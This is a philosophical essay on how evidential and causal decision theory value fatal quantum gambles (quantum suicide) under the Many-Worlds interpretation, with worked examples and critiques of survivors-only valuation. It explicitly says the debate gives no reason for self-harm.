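# Evidential decision theory and the self-interested agent in a branching Many-Worlds universe

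## Branching worlds, evidential choice and self-interest

The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed the Many-Worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and values should choose between acts. One question that involves both subjects is how an agent who cares only about their own future should rate a gamble that kills them in some branches and leaves them alive in others. A few writers have held that such an agent can disregard the branches where they die, because the agent will never experience them. But many prominent supporters of Many-Worlds think the gamble is just as bad as it would be in a world with a single future.

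The answer depends on the agent's decision rule, what the agent values, and what it infers from being alive to observe anything. Writers on the subject often conflate these three factors.

### One quantum coin

A silver atom has a property called spin, and measuring it along a given axis gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the atom can be in a superposition of the two. Physicists write this state as a|up⟩ + b|down⟩ and call the numbers a and b amplitudes. In the textbook account, measurement makes the superposition collapse at random to one result, and the chance of each result is the squared size of its amplitude (the Born rule). If a and b are both 1/√2, each result has a chance of one half, like a fair coin toss.

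Everett left out the collapse. The measuring device and the person reading it are also made of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation should govern them too. During the measurement, the superposition then spreads to the device and the person. The total state now has two parts, called branches: one in which the device reads up and the person has seen up, and another in which the device reads down and the person has seen down. The branches stop affecting each other because countless interactions with the surroundings destroy any noticeable interference between them, a process called decoherence. Nothing in the equation marks one branch as the real one.

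Each branch still has a squared amplitude in the mathematics, which is its weight. A fair quantum coin produces two branches, each of weight 1/2. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the physicist Lev Vaidman calls this weight the "measure of existence" of a world and points out that nobody can feel it. A lamp looks no dimmer to a person in a branch of tiny weight.

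The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its outcomes. Ten tosses give 1,024 possible sequences, each of weight 1/1,024, and 672 of them contain four, five or six ups. Most of the people who remember making the tosses therefore have a record that looks random. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, used this kind of reasoning to explain how events can look random to observers in a world described by a theory with no randomness in it.

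### What weight means when everything happens

Counting sequences works here only because the coin is fair. If the physicist prepares the atom with weights of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, there is still one up result and one down result, so counting them doesn't explain why up should matter more. A more basic puzzle is that people normally use probability where one thing happens instead of another, and here both happen.

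Suppose the agent can bet five dollars on up at even odds. One later self will certainly be five dollars richer and another five dollars poorer, so the agent needs a way to weigh the gain against the loss. Decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and rank acts by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In a branching world, something has to take the place of probability in that average. Branch weight is the obvious candidate because it gives the numbers that experiments support, but this leaves open why a rational agent should use it.

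Wallace (2018), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, argues that no other choice is rational. The proof develops one that the physicist David Deutsch published in 1999. It starts with two bets on the fair coin, where bet A pays a reward on up and bet B pays the same reward on down. Suppose that after the payout each later self erases the record of the result and keeps only the reward, or the lack of it. An agent who cares about rewards will not mind the erasure. But A and B now leave the world in the same physical state, so an agent whose preferences are over physical states must rate them equally, which means that branches of equal weight count equally. For unequal weights, take a bet that pays in a branch of weight 2/3 and not in the remaining branch of weight 1/3. The later self in the first branch can make a further measurement that splits it into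 two branches of weight 1/3, both with the reward. Two of the three equal branches now have the reward, so the original branch must count for two thirds. Wallace uses steps like these to show that an agent who satisfies the axioms ranks bets by expected utility, with branch weights as the probabilities.

The two most important axioms are that the agent does not care about branching as such and that the agent's present preferences agree with those of their later selves. Branch counting, the natural rival to the Born rule, gives every branch equal weight and cannot satisfy both. Wallace gives the example of a bet that pays a reward of utility r if a measurement comes out up. Under branch counting, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another measurement with nothing at stake, there are three branches, two of which contain the reward, so the bet is worth 2r/3, although nobody is better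 off. A worse problem is that there is no definite number of branches to count. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, and a slightly finer division of the same state can multiply their number without changing the total weight of each outcome.

Greaves (2003) arrives at the same rule in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, but with a different idea of what weight is. She thinks that an agent who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about. The agent should expect with certainty to see up and also to see down, though no single later self sees both. She takes weight to measure how much the agent should care about each later self. In her example, if the agent signs a form, the later self who sees up has to eat olives, which the agent hates, and the one who sees down gets chocolate. If the agent doesn't sign, neither eats anything. Suppose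 the chocolate is as much better than hunger as the olives are worse. The agent should then sign when the chocolate branch has the greater weight, because the agent cares more about the later self in that branch, not because chocolate is more likely.

Greaves doubts that a proof like Deutsch's or Wallace's can compel an unwilling agent to adopt this weighting. The versions she examined assume that the agent does not mind how a laboratory carries out a measurement, but someone who cares how many later selves they have would mind. So she accepts the weighting as a basic part of rationality, much as people accept concern for their own later selves without a proof. She also conjectures that these degrees of care can serve in place of probability when scientists test theories.

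She mostly describes weight as a relation between a person and their later selves, but she allows that it could hold between whole branches instead. The two readings give the same advice for ordinary bets, but the difference matters a good deal for fatal gambles. In a branch where the agent is dead, a relation between persons cannot hold because the agent has no later self there, while a relation between branches still holds at full strength.

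### Whose future

People who speak of "my future" normally assume that they have only one. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this assumption with an imaginary operation in which surgeons divide a person's brain and place each half in a new body. Both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. Because they are two people, they cannot both be identical to the original, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone continues the earlier person's mental life in the right way, whether or not that someone is the same person.

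In a branching world this happens to everyone all the time. Vaidman writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he can trace his memories to one particular Lev in 2020, but many Levs in 2030 will trace theirs to him, and he thinks it meaningless to ask which of them he will be. The philosopher Simon Saunders, who also defends Many-Worlds, has argued instead that a person about to branch should expect to become exactly one of the later people and should feel unsure which. Greaves replies that there is no hidden fact to be unsure about. Theories of personal identity differ on this point, but the definitions below do not depend on it.

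An agent's successor is a later person in some branch who continues the agent's memories and character. An egoist is an agent whose utility depends only on how their own successors fare. An altruist's utility also depends on how other people fare, including in branches where the agent is dead. Egoists and altruists differ in what they want, and either can follow any decision rule.

The word "egoist" is ambiguous, though. One egoist may want only that whatever successors they have do well. Another may also count it as a loss to have no successors in half of the branches by weight. These two can disagree only if some branch contains no successor.

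### Evidential choice

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act A with the highest value of

V(A) = Σ P(O|A) · U(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and P(O|A) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent performs A. This conditional probability reflects both what the act would cause and what it would be evidence of, and problems arise from the evidential part.

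In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which causing and indicating come apart. A transparent box contains £1,000. A closed box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if the prediction was that the agent would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supply numbers. Say the agent is 95% confident of finding the million if they take one box and 5% confident if they take both, and that utility is proportional to money. Then

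V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

The evidential agent takes one box. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes. The million is either already in the box or not, so this agent gives it the same probability p for both acts. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The second is larger whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

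Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers answer that a friend who could see inside it would always advise taking both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the dispute in terms of upstream factors, which the act does not influence, such as the prediction. An evidential agent revises their estimate of these factors according to the act under consideration, whereas a causal agent holds it fixed. David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, complained in 1981 that the evidential approach amounts to managing the news.

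Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the charge, because followers of some other theories take one box without managing any news. In their own case, a prisoner's captors have tossed a coin. The prisoner will go free on heads, and something terrible will happen on tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, red nine times in ten on tails and green nine times in ten on heads. A prisoner who sees red can pay a dollar to make any later flash red regardless of the coin, and then forgets the round. Someone who never pays should be 90% confident of tails on seeing red. Someone who always pays cannot tell whether a red light is a real signal or a rigged one, so they are less confident of tails. The evidential agent therefore pays, although the dollar buys only better news.

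Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view about what people should infer when they do not know which moment they are in. The worry still seems to apply to fatal gambles, because an agent who takes comfort in never observing their own death looks like someone avoiding bad news while the bad outcome happens anyway.

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that is best according to the probabilities they held before observing anything, and sticks to it whatever they observe. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a closely related theory whose followers take one box in Newcomb's problem because, at the start of their lives, they would have wanted to bind themselves to do so.

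### The fatal lottery

The problem case is a lottery that an agent can enter or decline. If the agent declines, life goes on as before in every branch. If the agent enters, a quantum measurement produces two outcomes. The agent lives and wins a prize in a branch of weight w, and dies too quickly to notice anything in a branch of weight 1 − w. Other people live on in both. With a fair quantum coin, w is 1/2.

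In a world with a single future, entering the lottery means an even chance of death, and an egoist who enjoys life would want an enormous prize before agreeing, if any prize were enough. In a branching world, the same egoist is certain to have a successor, and all their successors win. The lottery's value to the egoist then depends on whether the fatal branch counts at its full weight or the egoist may average over the survivors alone. The dispute over Newcomb's problem does not settle this, because the lottery involves no predictor and the choice is not evidence about anything causally prior to it. An evidential agent and a causal agent who treat the branches alike will therefore give the lottery the same value.

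The case includes the words "at once" because, with any delay, a doomed successor would briefly exist and could wonder which branch they were in. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, avoids this by using vacuum decay. Physicists have known since the 1970s that the space around us may not be in its lowest energy state. If it is not, a bubble of lower energy could form at random and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached, and nobody could see it coming. Vacuum decay is a better test of egoists than of altruists, because it leaves nobody bereaved in the region it destroys.

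Nothing in this debate gives anyone a reason to harm themselves. Critics of quantum immortality are firm about this, and so is Turchin (2018), who defends the thesis in *Forever and Again*. The thesis is that an agent should expect always to survive because some branch always contains a living successor. Turchin calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, and he urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

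Several people came up with the thought experiment independently. The physicist Euan Squires discussed it in a book first published in 1986. According to O'Brien, Squires held that under Many-Worlds, an observer whose life depends on a quantum measurement should always expect to survive, since survival is the only result they could observe. Turchin also credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about it in 1988, and Bruno Marchal with the idea, which Tegmark later popularised.

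Tegmark was looking for a test of Many-Worlds, not giving advice about gambles. If collapse is real, the chance of surviving ten fair rounds is 1 in 1,024. If every outcome occurs, someone with the agent's memories is certain to survive. Tegmark argued that this survivor could rule out collapse with about 99.9% confidence but could never persuade anyone else, because onlookers see the agent die in branches with almost all of the weight. A person could accept this inference about the evidence and still refuse the gamble, because it doesn't show that the gamble is worth taking.

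O'Brien cites Tegmark's 1998 work as an example of the view that agents should expect to survive. He contrasts this with the view of the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, who see no good reason to treat survival differently from any other quantum outcome. Papineau goes further than the other two and denies that survivors gain any evidence for Many-Worlds. The theory guarantees only that somebody survives, he argues, while a survivor's evidence is the more specific fact that they are the one who did.

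## How an evidential egoist values a gamble with a fatal branch

Two egoists can agree about the physics of the fatal lottery, the size of the prize and the worth of their own lives, and still value the lottery very differently, depending on whether they include the branch in which the agent dies when they average over the branches.

### Two ways to take the average

Under all-branch valuation, the egoist averages over every branch by weight, and death has a utility like any other outcome:

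V(all) = Σ w · u

Here w is the weight of a branch and u is the utility of what happens to the agent in it. The sum covers every branch that follows from the act, so the weights add up to one. Wallace calls this the "Born-rule strategy". He points out that an agent who adopts it chooses between bets in the same way as someone with a single future whose confidence in each outcome matches its objective chance. Learning that Many-Worlds is true therefore doesn't change how an all-branch egoist values the lottery.

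Under survivors-only valuation, the egoist averages over just the branches with a living successor:

V(survivors) = Σ(alive) w · u / Σ(alive) w

The division rescales the weights of those branches so that they add up to one again.

Suppose life as it is has a utility of 100, the prize adds 10, and death has a utility of 0. A fair quantum coin decides the lottery, so the survival weight is 0.5. Declining leaves the egoist with 100 in every branch, and both valuations rate it at 100. Entering comes out as

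V(all) = 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55

V(survivors) = (0.5 × 110) / 0.5 = 110

The all-branch egoist refuses and the survivors-only egoist accepts.

The all-branch egoist would enter the gamble if the odds of survival were good enough. With a survival weight of w, entering is worth 110w, which is more than 100 only if w is above 100/110, or about 0.91. At even odds, the egoist would enter only if the prize were worth more than 100, the value of everything else in the egoist's life.

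The survivors-only egoist values the lottery at 110 whether the survival weight w is a half or a millionth, because w appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This egoist therefore accepts any prize, however small, at any nonzero odds of survival. When w is zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

### Why zero differs from leaving death out

The survivors-only egoist discards the fatal branches altogether, which is different from considering death neither good nor bad and giving it a utility of zero. The all-branch egoist in the example gave death a utility of zero and still refused the gamble. O'Brien makes the same distinction in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* when describing people who expect always to survive.

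A branch with a utility of zero adds nothing to the sum, so both egoists initially get 55. Their values differ because the survivors-only egoist then divides by 0.5, which in effect adds the fatal branch's weight to the survivor's.

Zero has no special meaning on a utility scale. If the all-branch egoist added 1,000 to every utility, including that of death, the lottery would be worth 1,055 and declining 1,100, so the egoist would still decline. Death counts against the lottery because it lies 100 points below life as it is.

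Choosing a different fixed utility for death will not turn one valuation into the other. For the all-branch sum to reach 110 in this lottery, death would need a utility of 110, the same as winning. If the prize added 50 instead of 10, death would need a utility of 150. The survivors-only calculation in effect gives death the average utility of the other branches, so an egoist who uses it is not expressing a view about how bad death is.

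Economists have a theory with nearly this structure, called weighted expected utility. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a definition and credits the theory to a 1983 paper by Chew. Each outcome has a multiplier k as well as a probability p and a utility u, and the value of a gamble is

V = Σ k · p · u / Σ k · p

If all the multipliers are equal, this is ordinary expected utility. If every outcome except death has a multiplier of 1, and the multiplier for death shrinks towards zero, the result approaches survivors-only valuation. The theory requires every multiplier to be positive, so it excludes survivors-only valuation itself, but it allows many valuations between those of the two egoists. For example, an egoist who gave death a multiplier of 0.1 would value the lottery at 55/0.55 = 100 and be indifferent to entering.

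Lin also rewrites the formula so that each outcome contributes k · u + (1 − k) · V, where V is the value of the whole gamble. When k is zero, the outcome contributes V regardless of its own utility, which is why death had to count as 110 in one lottery and 150 in another.

If death counts at the average of the other outcomes, any outcome below that average ranks below death, even if it is a good life. The blog post *Quantum suicide what worlds count* compares two lotteries. In each, two strangers put equal sums into a pot and a quantum event decides who gets it. The loser dies in one lottery and lives in the other. Suppose each starts with 100 and stakes 10, so the winner has 110 and a surviving loser has 90. When the loser lives, both valuations rate the lottery at 100, the same as not playing. When the loser dies, the all-branch value falls to 55 and the survivors-only value rises to 110.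 The survivors-only egoist would therefore rather die in the losing branch than live there slightly poorer. The post calls the reasoning behind the fatal version faulty because it assumes that only the worlds one is around to experience count.

### Turchin's case for the survivors

Turchin suggests that evidential decision theory favours quantum immortality. In his example, which he warns readers not to act on, Bob has a 0.1 chance of winning 1,000 dollars. If utility is proportional to money, an ordinary lottery ticket with these odds is worth 100 dollars to him. It is worth the same under Many-Worlds, because one of ten equal copies of Bob wins 1,000 dollars and the other nine win nothing, for an average of 100. Turchin reports an objection from V. Kosoy, roughly that quantum immortality should not affect the choices of anyone who calculates expected utility correctly.

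Turchin then supposes that Bob is asleep during the draw and never wakes up if the ticket loses. Turchin argues that Bob cannot be one of the copies that no longer exist. If Bob counts only the copies that do exist, he is sure to win $1,000. If he also counts the worlds without him, the game is unattractive.

The dollar amounts include Bob's winnings but not the value of his life. Suppose he values his life at 1,000,000 dollars. Declining is then worth 1,000,000 and the ordinary lottery 1,000,100. The fatal lottery is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 100,100 by all-branch valuation, but 1,001,000 by survivors-only valuation, which is more than the ordinary lottery is worth.

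To explain why someone might prefer the second figure, Turchin divides values into two kinds. Some people care about what happens across all the worlds, like a parent who wants a child to be looked after. Others care only about what they might feel, and can ignore the worlds in which they feel nothing. Although this distinction is about what people want, Turchin matches the first kind of values with causal decision theory and the second with evidential decision theory. He argues that evidential recommendations depend only on existing experiences, and Bob can only experience not being killed.

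Turchin cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) for the contrast between the two theories, but the paper doesn't support this reading. It uses the standard evidential formula and takes the outcomes to be whatever the agent values for its own sake. An agent may value only experiences, but the formula doesn't require this, and the paper defines causal decision theory with the same outcomes and utilities.

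In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2018) argues that this holds for decision theory in general. An agent who acts to make a child happy is guided by how much the child's happiness matters to the agent now, and need not live to see it. Price imagines creatures whose lives are so short that every decision they make is like a deathbed decision, and decision theory would still apply to them.

Soares and Levinstein take their title from a story about an agent who is bound to die. Death meets a traveller in Damascus and says he is coming for them tomorrow. The traveller, who values their own life at 1,000 dollars, can stay or pay one dollar to flee to Aleppo. Death chose yesterday which city to visit, using a perfect prediction of what the traveller would do. For an evidential agent, either choice is therefore conclusive evidence that Death will be in the chosen city. Dying counts as an outcome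 with a utility of 0, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, and the agent stays. If evidential agents considered only experiences they would survive to have, they would have nothing to average in either city.

### What an evidential agent conditions on

The same formula applies to the fatal lottery, where the two outcomes are living through it and dying in it. If branch weights serve as the probabilities,

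V(enter) = P(live|enter) · U(enter and live) + P(die|enter) · U(enter and die)

= 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55

The survivors-only figure of 110 also appears, as U(enter and live). It measures how good it would be to learn that one had entered the lottery and survived. But the egoist can choose only whether to enter, so "enter and live" is not an available act.

Evidential agents also take account of what they already know, but the egoist knows only that they are alive before the measurement, which is equally compatible with both later branches. To rule out the fatal branch, they would need to know that they are alive afterwards, which only the successor can know. In *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019), the agent's expected utility before the measurement is a sum over all the branches, with weights that add up to one. The agent rescales their own branch to count as the whole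 system only after branching. Papineau calls doing this too early "premature renormalisation".

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the news that one is performing it. The egoist receives this news while still alive, and for an all-branch egoist, learning that they are about to enter the lottery is bad news. Turchin's suggestion may still sound plausible because the theory is known for "managing the news".

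Evidential agents will sometimes pay to stay ignorant. One exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* is to show that in Newcomb's problem they would pay the predictor £500 not to reveal what is in the closed box. If they knew the contents, they would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. So they gain from not knowing, at least by their own reckoning. The egoist in the fatal lottery doesn't have this reason to stay ignorant, because nobody there arranges the outcomes based on a prediction of what the egoist will do.

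Another objection is that Turchin's reason would apply equally in a world with a single future, where Bob cannot experience being dead either. If that were enough to remove death from an evidential agent's calculation, the agent should accept fatal gambles there too, even though there might be no survivor to enjoy the prize.

The calculation above does rely on using branch weights as probabilities. If Greaves is right that the egoist has nothing to be uncertain about, there is only one outcome, with a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to

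V(enter) = U(the whole branching state)

The gamble's value to the egoist depends entirely on how the egoist rates whole states. An egoist can follow evidential decision theory correctly and get either 55, by rating states by the all-branch sum, or 110, by rating them by the survivors' average.

Price thinks that choices in a branching world are like this. He argues that an agent who maximises the weighted sum over branches already has a preference between whole quantum states, and that rationality does not dictate which preferences to have. He lists Squires's game among the options that might appeal to someone, as a trade of quantity for quality. Greaves, whose view Price criticises, agrees that an agent can rank whole arrays of branches, and thinks this no less coherent than ranking ordinary lotteries. O'Brien defends the survivors-only egoist in a similar way. He argues that whether oblivion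 belongs in a purely self-interested calculation is a question of value, which an agent has to settle before applying any decision theory.

An evidential agent can be a survivors-only egoist, but only by adding a premise that evidential decision theory does not supply. The premise is either that the fatal branches do not affect how good the outcome as a whole is for the agent, or that the agent may condition in advance on having survived. The second is harder to defend, because it treats as evidence something the agent does not yet know.

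### Why causal decision theory gives the same answer

A causal agent replaces P(live|enter) with P(live|do(enter)). In the version Soares and Levinstein use, this is the probability of living if an outside intervention set the act and left everything before it unchanged.

In Damascus the two kinds of probability differ greatly. A causal traveller who is 90% confident of staying thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing is worth 899 dollars to them and staying is worth 100. But when the traveller notices this, they become more confident of fleeing, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. On an account by the philosopher James Joyce, the traveller should keep revising until the two acts look equally good, which happens when the traveller is 50.05% confident of staying.

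The fatal lottery doesn't raise this problem for a causal agent because it involves no predictor. P(live|enter) and P(live|do(enter)) are both 0.5, so a causal egoist, like an evidential one, values entering at 55 under all-branch valuation and 110 under survivors-only valuation.

An evidential egoist and a causal egoist can choose differently if a predictor sets the survival weight. Suppose a predictor who is always right prepared the atom yesterday, with a survival weight of 0.95 if they expected the egoist to enter and 0.05 if they expected the egoist to decline. Under all-branch valuation, an evidential egoist should enter, because entering is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. A causal egoist who is sure they will decline takes the weight to be 0.05 already, so they value entering at 0.05 × 110 = 5.5 and decline. Under survivors-only valuation, both enter, because the weight cancels.

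### A preference that reverses

Survivors-only valuation runs into difficulty when the lottery is one event in a longer series. Suppose an even quantum split comes before the lottery. On the good side, the egoist has the life worth 100 and can then enter the lottery. On the bad side, the egoist has a life worth 0 and there is no lottery. The survivors-only egoist has to count the bad side because a successor is alive there.

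On the good side, after the split, the egoist compares 110 with 100 and enters. But suppose the egoist makes a plan before the split. If the plan is to decline, they will have a life worth 100 at weight 0.5 and a life worth 0 at weight 0.5:

V(decline) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

If the plan is to enter, the good side divides into a winner of weight 0.25 and a death of weight 0.25:

V(enter) = (0.25 × 110 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.25 + 0.5) = 27.5 / 0.75 ≈ 36.7

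The egoist plans to decline but wants to enter on reaching the good side, despite having learned nothing that the plan had not allowed for. An all-branch egoist prefers to decline both before and after the split. Declining is worth 50 and entering 27.5 before it, and the values are 100 and 55 after it.

The reversal occurs because the lottery removes successors only from the good side. Before the split, half of the surviving weight has the good life if the egoist plans to decline, but only a third does if the egoist plans to enter, and a prize worth 10 is too small to make up for the difference. After the split, the egoist on the good side no longer counts the person on the bad side as a successor, so entering doesn't increase the share of successors who are worse off.

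If the life on the bad side is worth b, then before the split declining is worth (100 + b)/2 and entering is worth (110 + 2b)/3. These are equal when b is 80. If b is any lower, even if that life is far from terrible, the egoist plans to decline a lottery that they will later want to enter.

This violates the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates the axiom with a driver who prefers route X to route Y. Both routes start beyond a bridge that may be closed, and if it is, the driver must take a long detour whichever route they prefer. According to the axiom, the chance of a detour should not change the driver's preference. The survivors-only egoist prefers the lottery to life as it is, but reverses this preference when an equal chance of the bad life is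 added to both.

Real people violate the independence axiom too, as the economist Maurice Allais observed, and theories such as weighted expected utility allow for it. The usual objection is practical. Violations have a reputation for making an agent's choices inconsistent over time, as Etchart-Vincent (2002) notes in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*.

This can leave the egoist worse off. Suppose that before the split they can pay a fee worth 5 on both sides to close the lottery. Their prospects would then be worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × (−5) = 45, which is better than 36.7 with it open, so they pay. On the good side, they can then pay another 5 to reopen it. They would have 95 if they left it closed, and the winner would have 100 after both fees, so they pay again and enter. The egoist has now taken the same gamble they could have taken without paying either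 fee. The winner has 100 instead of 110, and the person on the bad side has −5 instead of 0.

Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such cases to defend every axiom of expected utility, including independence. The reversal also violates an assumption of Wallace's proof, that an agent's present preferences agree with those of their later selves. A survivors-only egoist still uses branch weights to compare one survivor with another, but cannot rely on that proof to justify using them in choices that involve fatal branches.

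*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* maintains, however, that rejecting the independence axiom does not by itself make an agent inconsistent. The egoist could, for example, foresee that they would reopen the lottery and so refuse to pay to close it. This saves the fees but leaves them with prospects worth 36.7, when they would have preferred the 50 that came with declining. Or they could stick to the original plan and decline on the good side. That avoids the loss, but only because they are no longer choosing by the survivors-only value of the options in front of them.

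Price has a more general reason to doubt the axioms. He asks whether it is better to leave 1,000 dollars to each of seven children, or 1,100 to six of them and 1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, yet many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Someone who cares about how good and bad fortune are spread over the branches might break the usual axioms for a similar reason. But this defends other agents better than it defends the survivors-only egoist, because someone who cared about the spread would still care about the bad branches after the split. The reversal happens because the egoist stops caring about them.

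A survivors-only egoist's plan also depends on whether a quantum coin or an ordinary one decides between the good life and the bad one, even with the same odds and the same lives at stake, so they would have to find out which it was before deciding. Suppose an ordinary coin has already landed, but the egoist doesn't know the result. Apart from the branching in the lottery, they have only one life ahead of them, so they should work out the survivors-only value in each case and average the two by probability. Declining is still worth 50, but entering is worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 0 = 55. They would plan to enter and would not change their mind later.

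## Whether an egoist may ignore the branches where they die

Survivors-only valuation depends on the premise that an egoist may ignore the branches where they die. Peter J. Lewis and David Lewis argued that anyone who accepts Many-Worlds should accept this premise. Neither accepted Many-Worlds, and both considered the premise an unwelcome consequence of the theory.

### Expecting only what one can experience

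Peter Lewis presented his argument in *What is it like to be Schrödinger's cat?* (2000). In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat spends an hour in a sealed box and dies if a radioactive atom decays, which has a 50% chance of happening. Lewis imagined inviting a person to join the cat. Anyone who refuses runs a significant risk of an unpleasant but nonlethal punishment. To keep the case about self-interest, he specified that the person does not care about the grief of friends and relatives.

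If the person stays outside and bets on the cat's fate, a different successor will see each result, and Lewis agreed that they should use the usual probabilities. If they get in, their only successor comes out unharmed. Lewis concluded that they should give survival a probability of 100%, because the relevant probabilities cover only the outcomes a successor sees. Getting in therefore seems better than risking the punishment, a conclusion Lewis considered absurd. His main target was the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of Many-Worlds, but he thought the argument applied to both.

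David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a lecture he gave in Canberra in June 2001 that was published in 2004, after his death. Researchers at the University of Manchester trace the core of the idea to the 1960s and Lewis's reading of science fiction. Lewis assumed that under Many-Worlds people should divide their expectations among future branches in proportion to their weight, which he called intensity. He took this to be a rule about which experiences to expect. Since there is no experience of being dead, he argued, nobody should expect it at all. Someone facing a fatal branch should set it aside and divide their expectations among the others. He thought this was a reason to hope that Many-Worlds is false, partly because he feared what condition the survivors would be in, but not a reason to believe that it is false.

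The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) asks whether a person can have a negative expectation, meaning an expectation of no further experiences. It imagines someone who splits like an amoeba into two people, one of whom soon dies. If the doomed one is conscious for a moment first, the original person should partly expect a brief experience followed by nothing. But there is nothing to anticipate on that side if the doomed one never wakes up.

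On Lewis's rule, then, a moment of consciousness makes a large difference to the lottery's value, and it is hard to see why it should. In the earlier example, a survivors-only egoist valued the lottery at 110. If the doomed successor lives for one more second, the egoist has to count that successor too, and the value falls to about 55.

### Papineau's reply

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, a 2003 reply to Peter Lewis, Papineau says the dispute depends on which of two premises one accepts. Under premise (I), an agent should weigh good and bad outcomes for their successors in proportion to probability. Under premise (II), the agent should weigh good and bad outcomes the same whether or not a successor is there to experience them.

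Premise (I) leads to survivors-only valuation, and from there to Lewis's conclusion. Premise (II) leads to all-branch valuation. On that valuation, getting into the box has a 50% probability of an acceptable outcome and a 50% probability of a terrible one, so the person should refuse and risk the punishment. Someone with a single future should do the same. Papineau could think of three reasons for preferring (I), and he rejected all of them.

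One argument for ignoring these branches is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any can be ignored. Papineau answers that a person can reasonably care whether their secret garden will flourish after they die, even if nobody will ever see it. He also points out that if an outcome is valuable because it contains one's future experiences, an outcome without them is worse by comparison. Finally, he raises the objection made earlier to Turchin's reasoning, that the same argument would let people with a single future ignore the risk of death.

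The comparison between outcomes is a weak objection to an egoist who averages only over the branches where they survive. The point about a single future is a stronger objection, because the egoist needs to explain why branching makes a difference.

Another possible reason for (I) is Peter Lewis's claim that the probabilities need rescaling, which Papineau calls premature renormalisation. Papineau replies that an agent's confidence should match the objective probabilities relative to the branch they are on when they decide. The person about to get into the box should therefore be 50% confident of surviving, and he sees no reason for them to adopt the 100% that applies to a later successor.

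The last reason he considers is that there may be no branch in which the agent dies. Some versions of the many-minds interpretation need conscious minds to pick out definite branches, because the mathematics allows many ways of dividing up the quantum state. If a branch exists only where a mind experiences it, premises (I) and (II) give the same advice whenever no minds would be left. But supporters of Many-Worlds usually use decoherence to define branches, which needs no minds, and Peter Lewis applied his argument to their theories as well. Even on the mind-dependent view, other people's experiences could sustain a branch in which the egoist dies, so the egoist's fatal branches would be missing only where everyone else would die too. Papineau remarks that it would not be very reassuring if a theory implied that the box was dangerous but destroying all sentient life was not.

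He also thinks that if Many-Worlds implied that an egoist should ignore death, this would count against the theory. Evolution gave people a strong inclination to avoid death, presumably because doing so served their ancestors' interests. But evolution favours traits that lead to more descendants, and these need not be best for the individual.

Papineau (2004) makes a similar reply to Lewis in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*. He sees no need to change the rule about weights when one branch is fatal. Someone facing an even chance of death can expect a future in which they die just as much as one in which they live. Lewis's conclusion follows only if people must ask what they will experience next instead of what will happen next.

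### Whether survival is certain

David Lewis also proposed the Principal Principle, which holds that a person's confidence in a proposition should match its objective chance unless they have special information about the outcome. The fatal lottery seems to violate this principle, because the good result has an objective chance of 50% but the agent is supposed to be certain of surviving.

In *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004), Ćirković argues that the conflict is an illusion. He asks what happens to an experimenter called Hugh in the brief interval after the measurement but before it affects him. If Hugh exists in every branch, and surviving means surviving in at least one, the chance that he survives is 100%. If branching replaces him with new people, the chance is zero. If he exists in only one of the two branches, it is 50%. In each case, Hugh's confidence that he will survive should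 equal that chance. The apparent conflict comes from confusing "Hugh will survive" with "the spin will be up in this particular branch".

This saves the Principal Principle but does not settle what the egoist should do, because the chance has to come from a theory of identity. Even certainty of survival is not enough reason to enter the lottery, because if Hugh is certain to live in at least one branch, he is just as certain to die in at least one.

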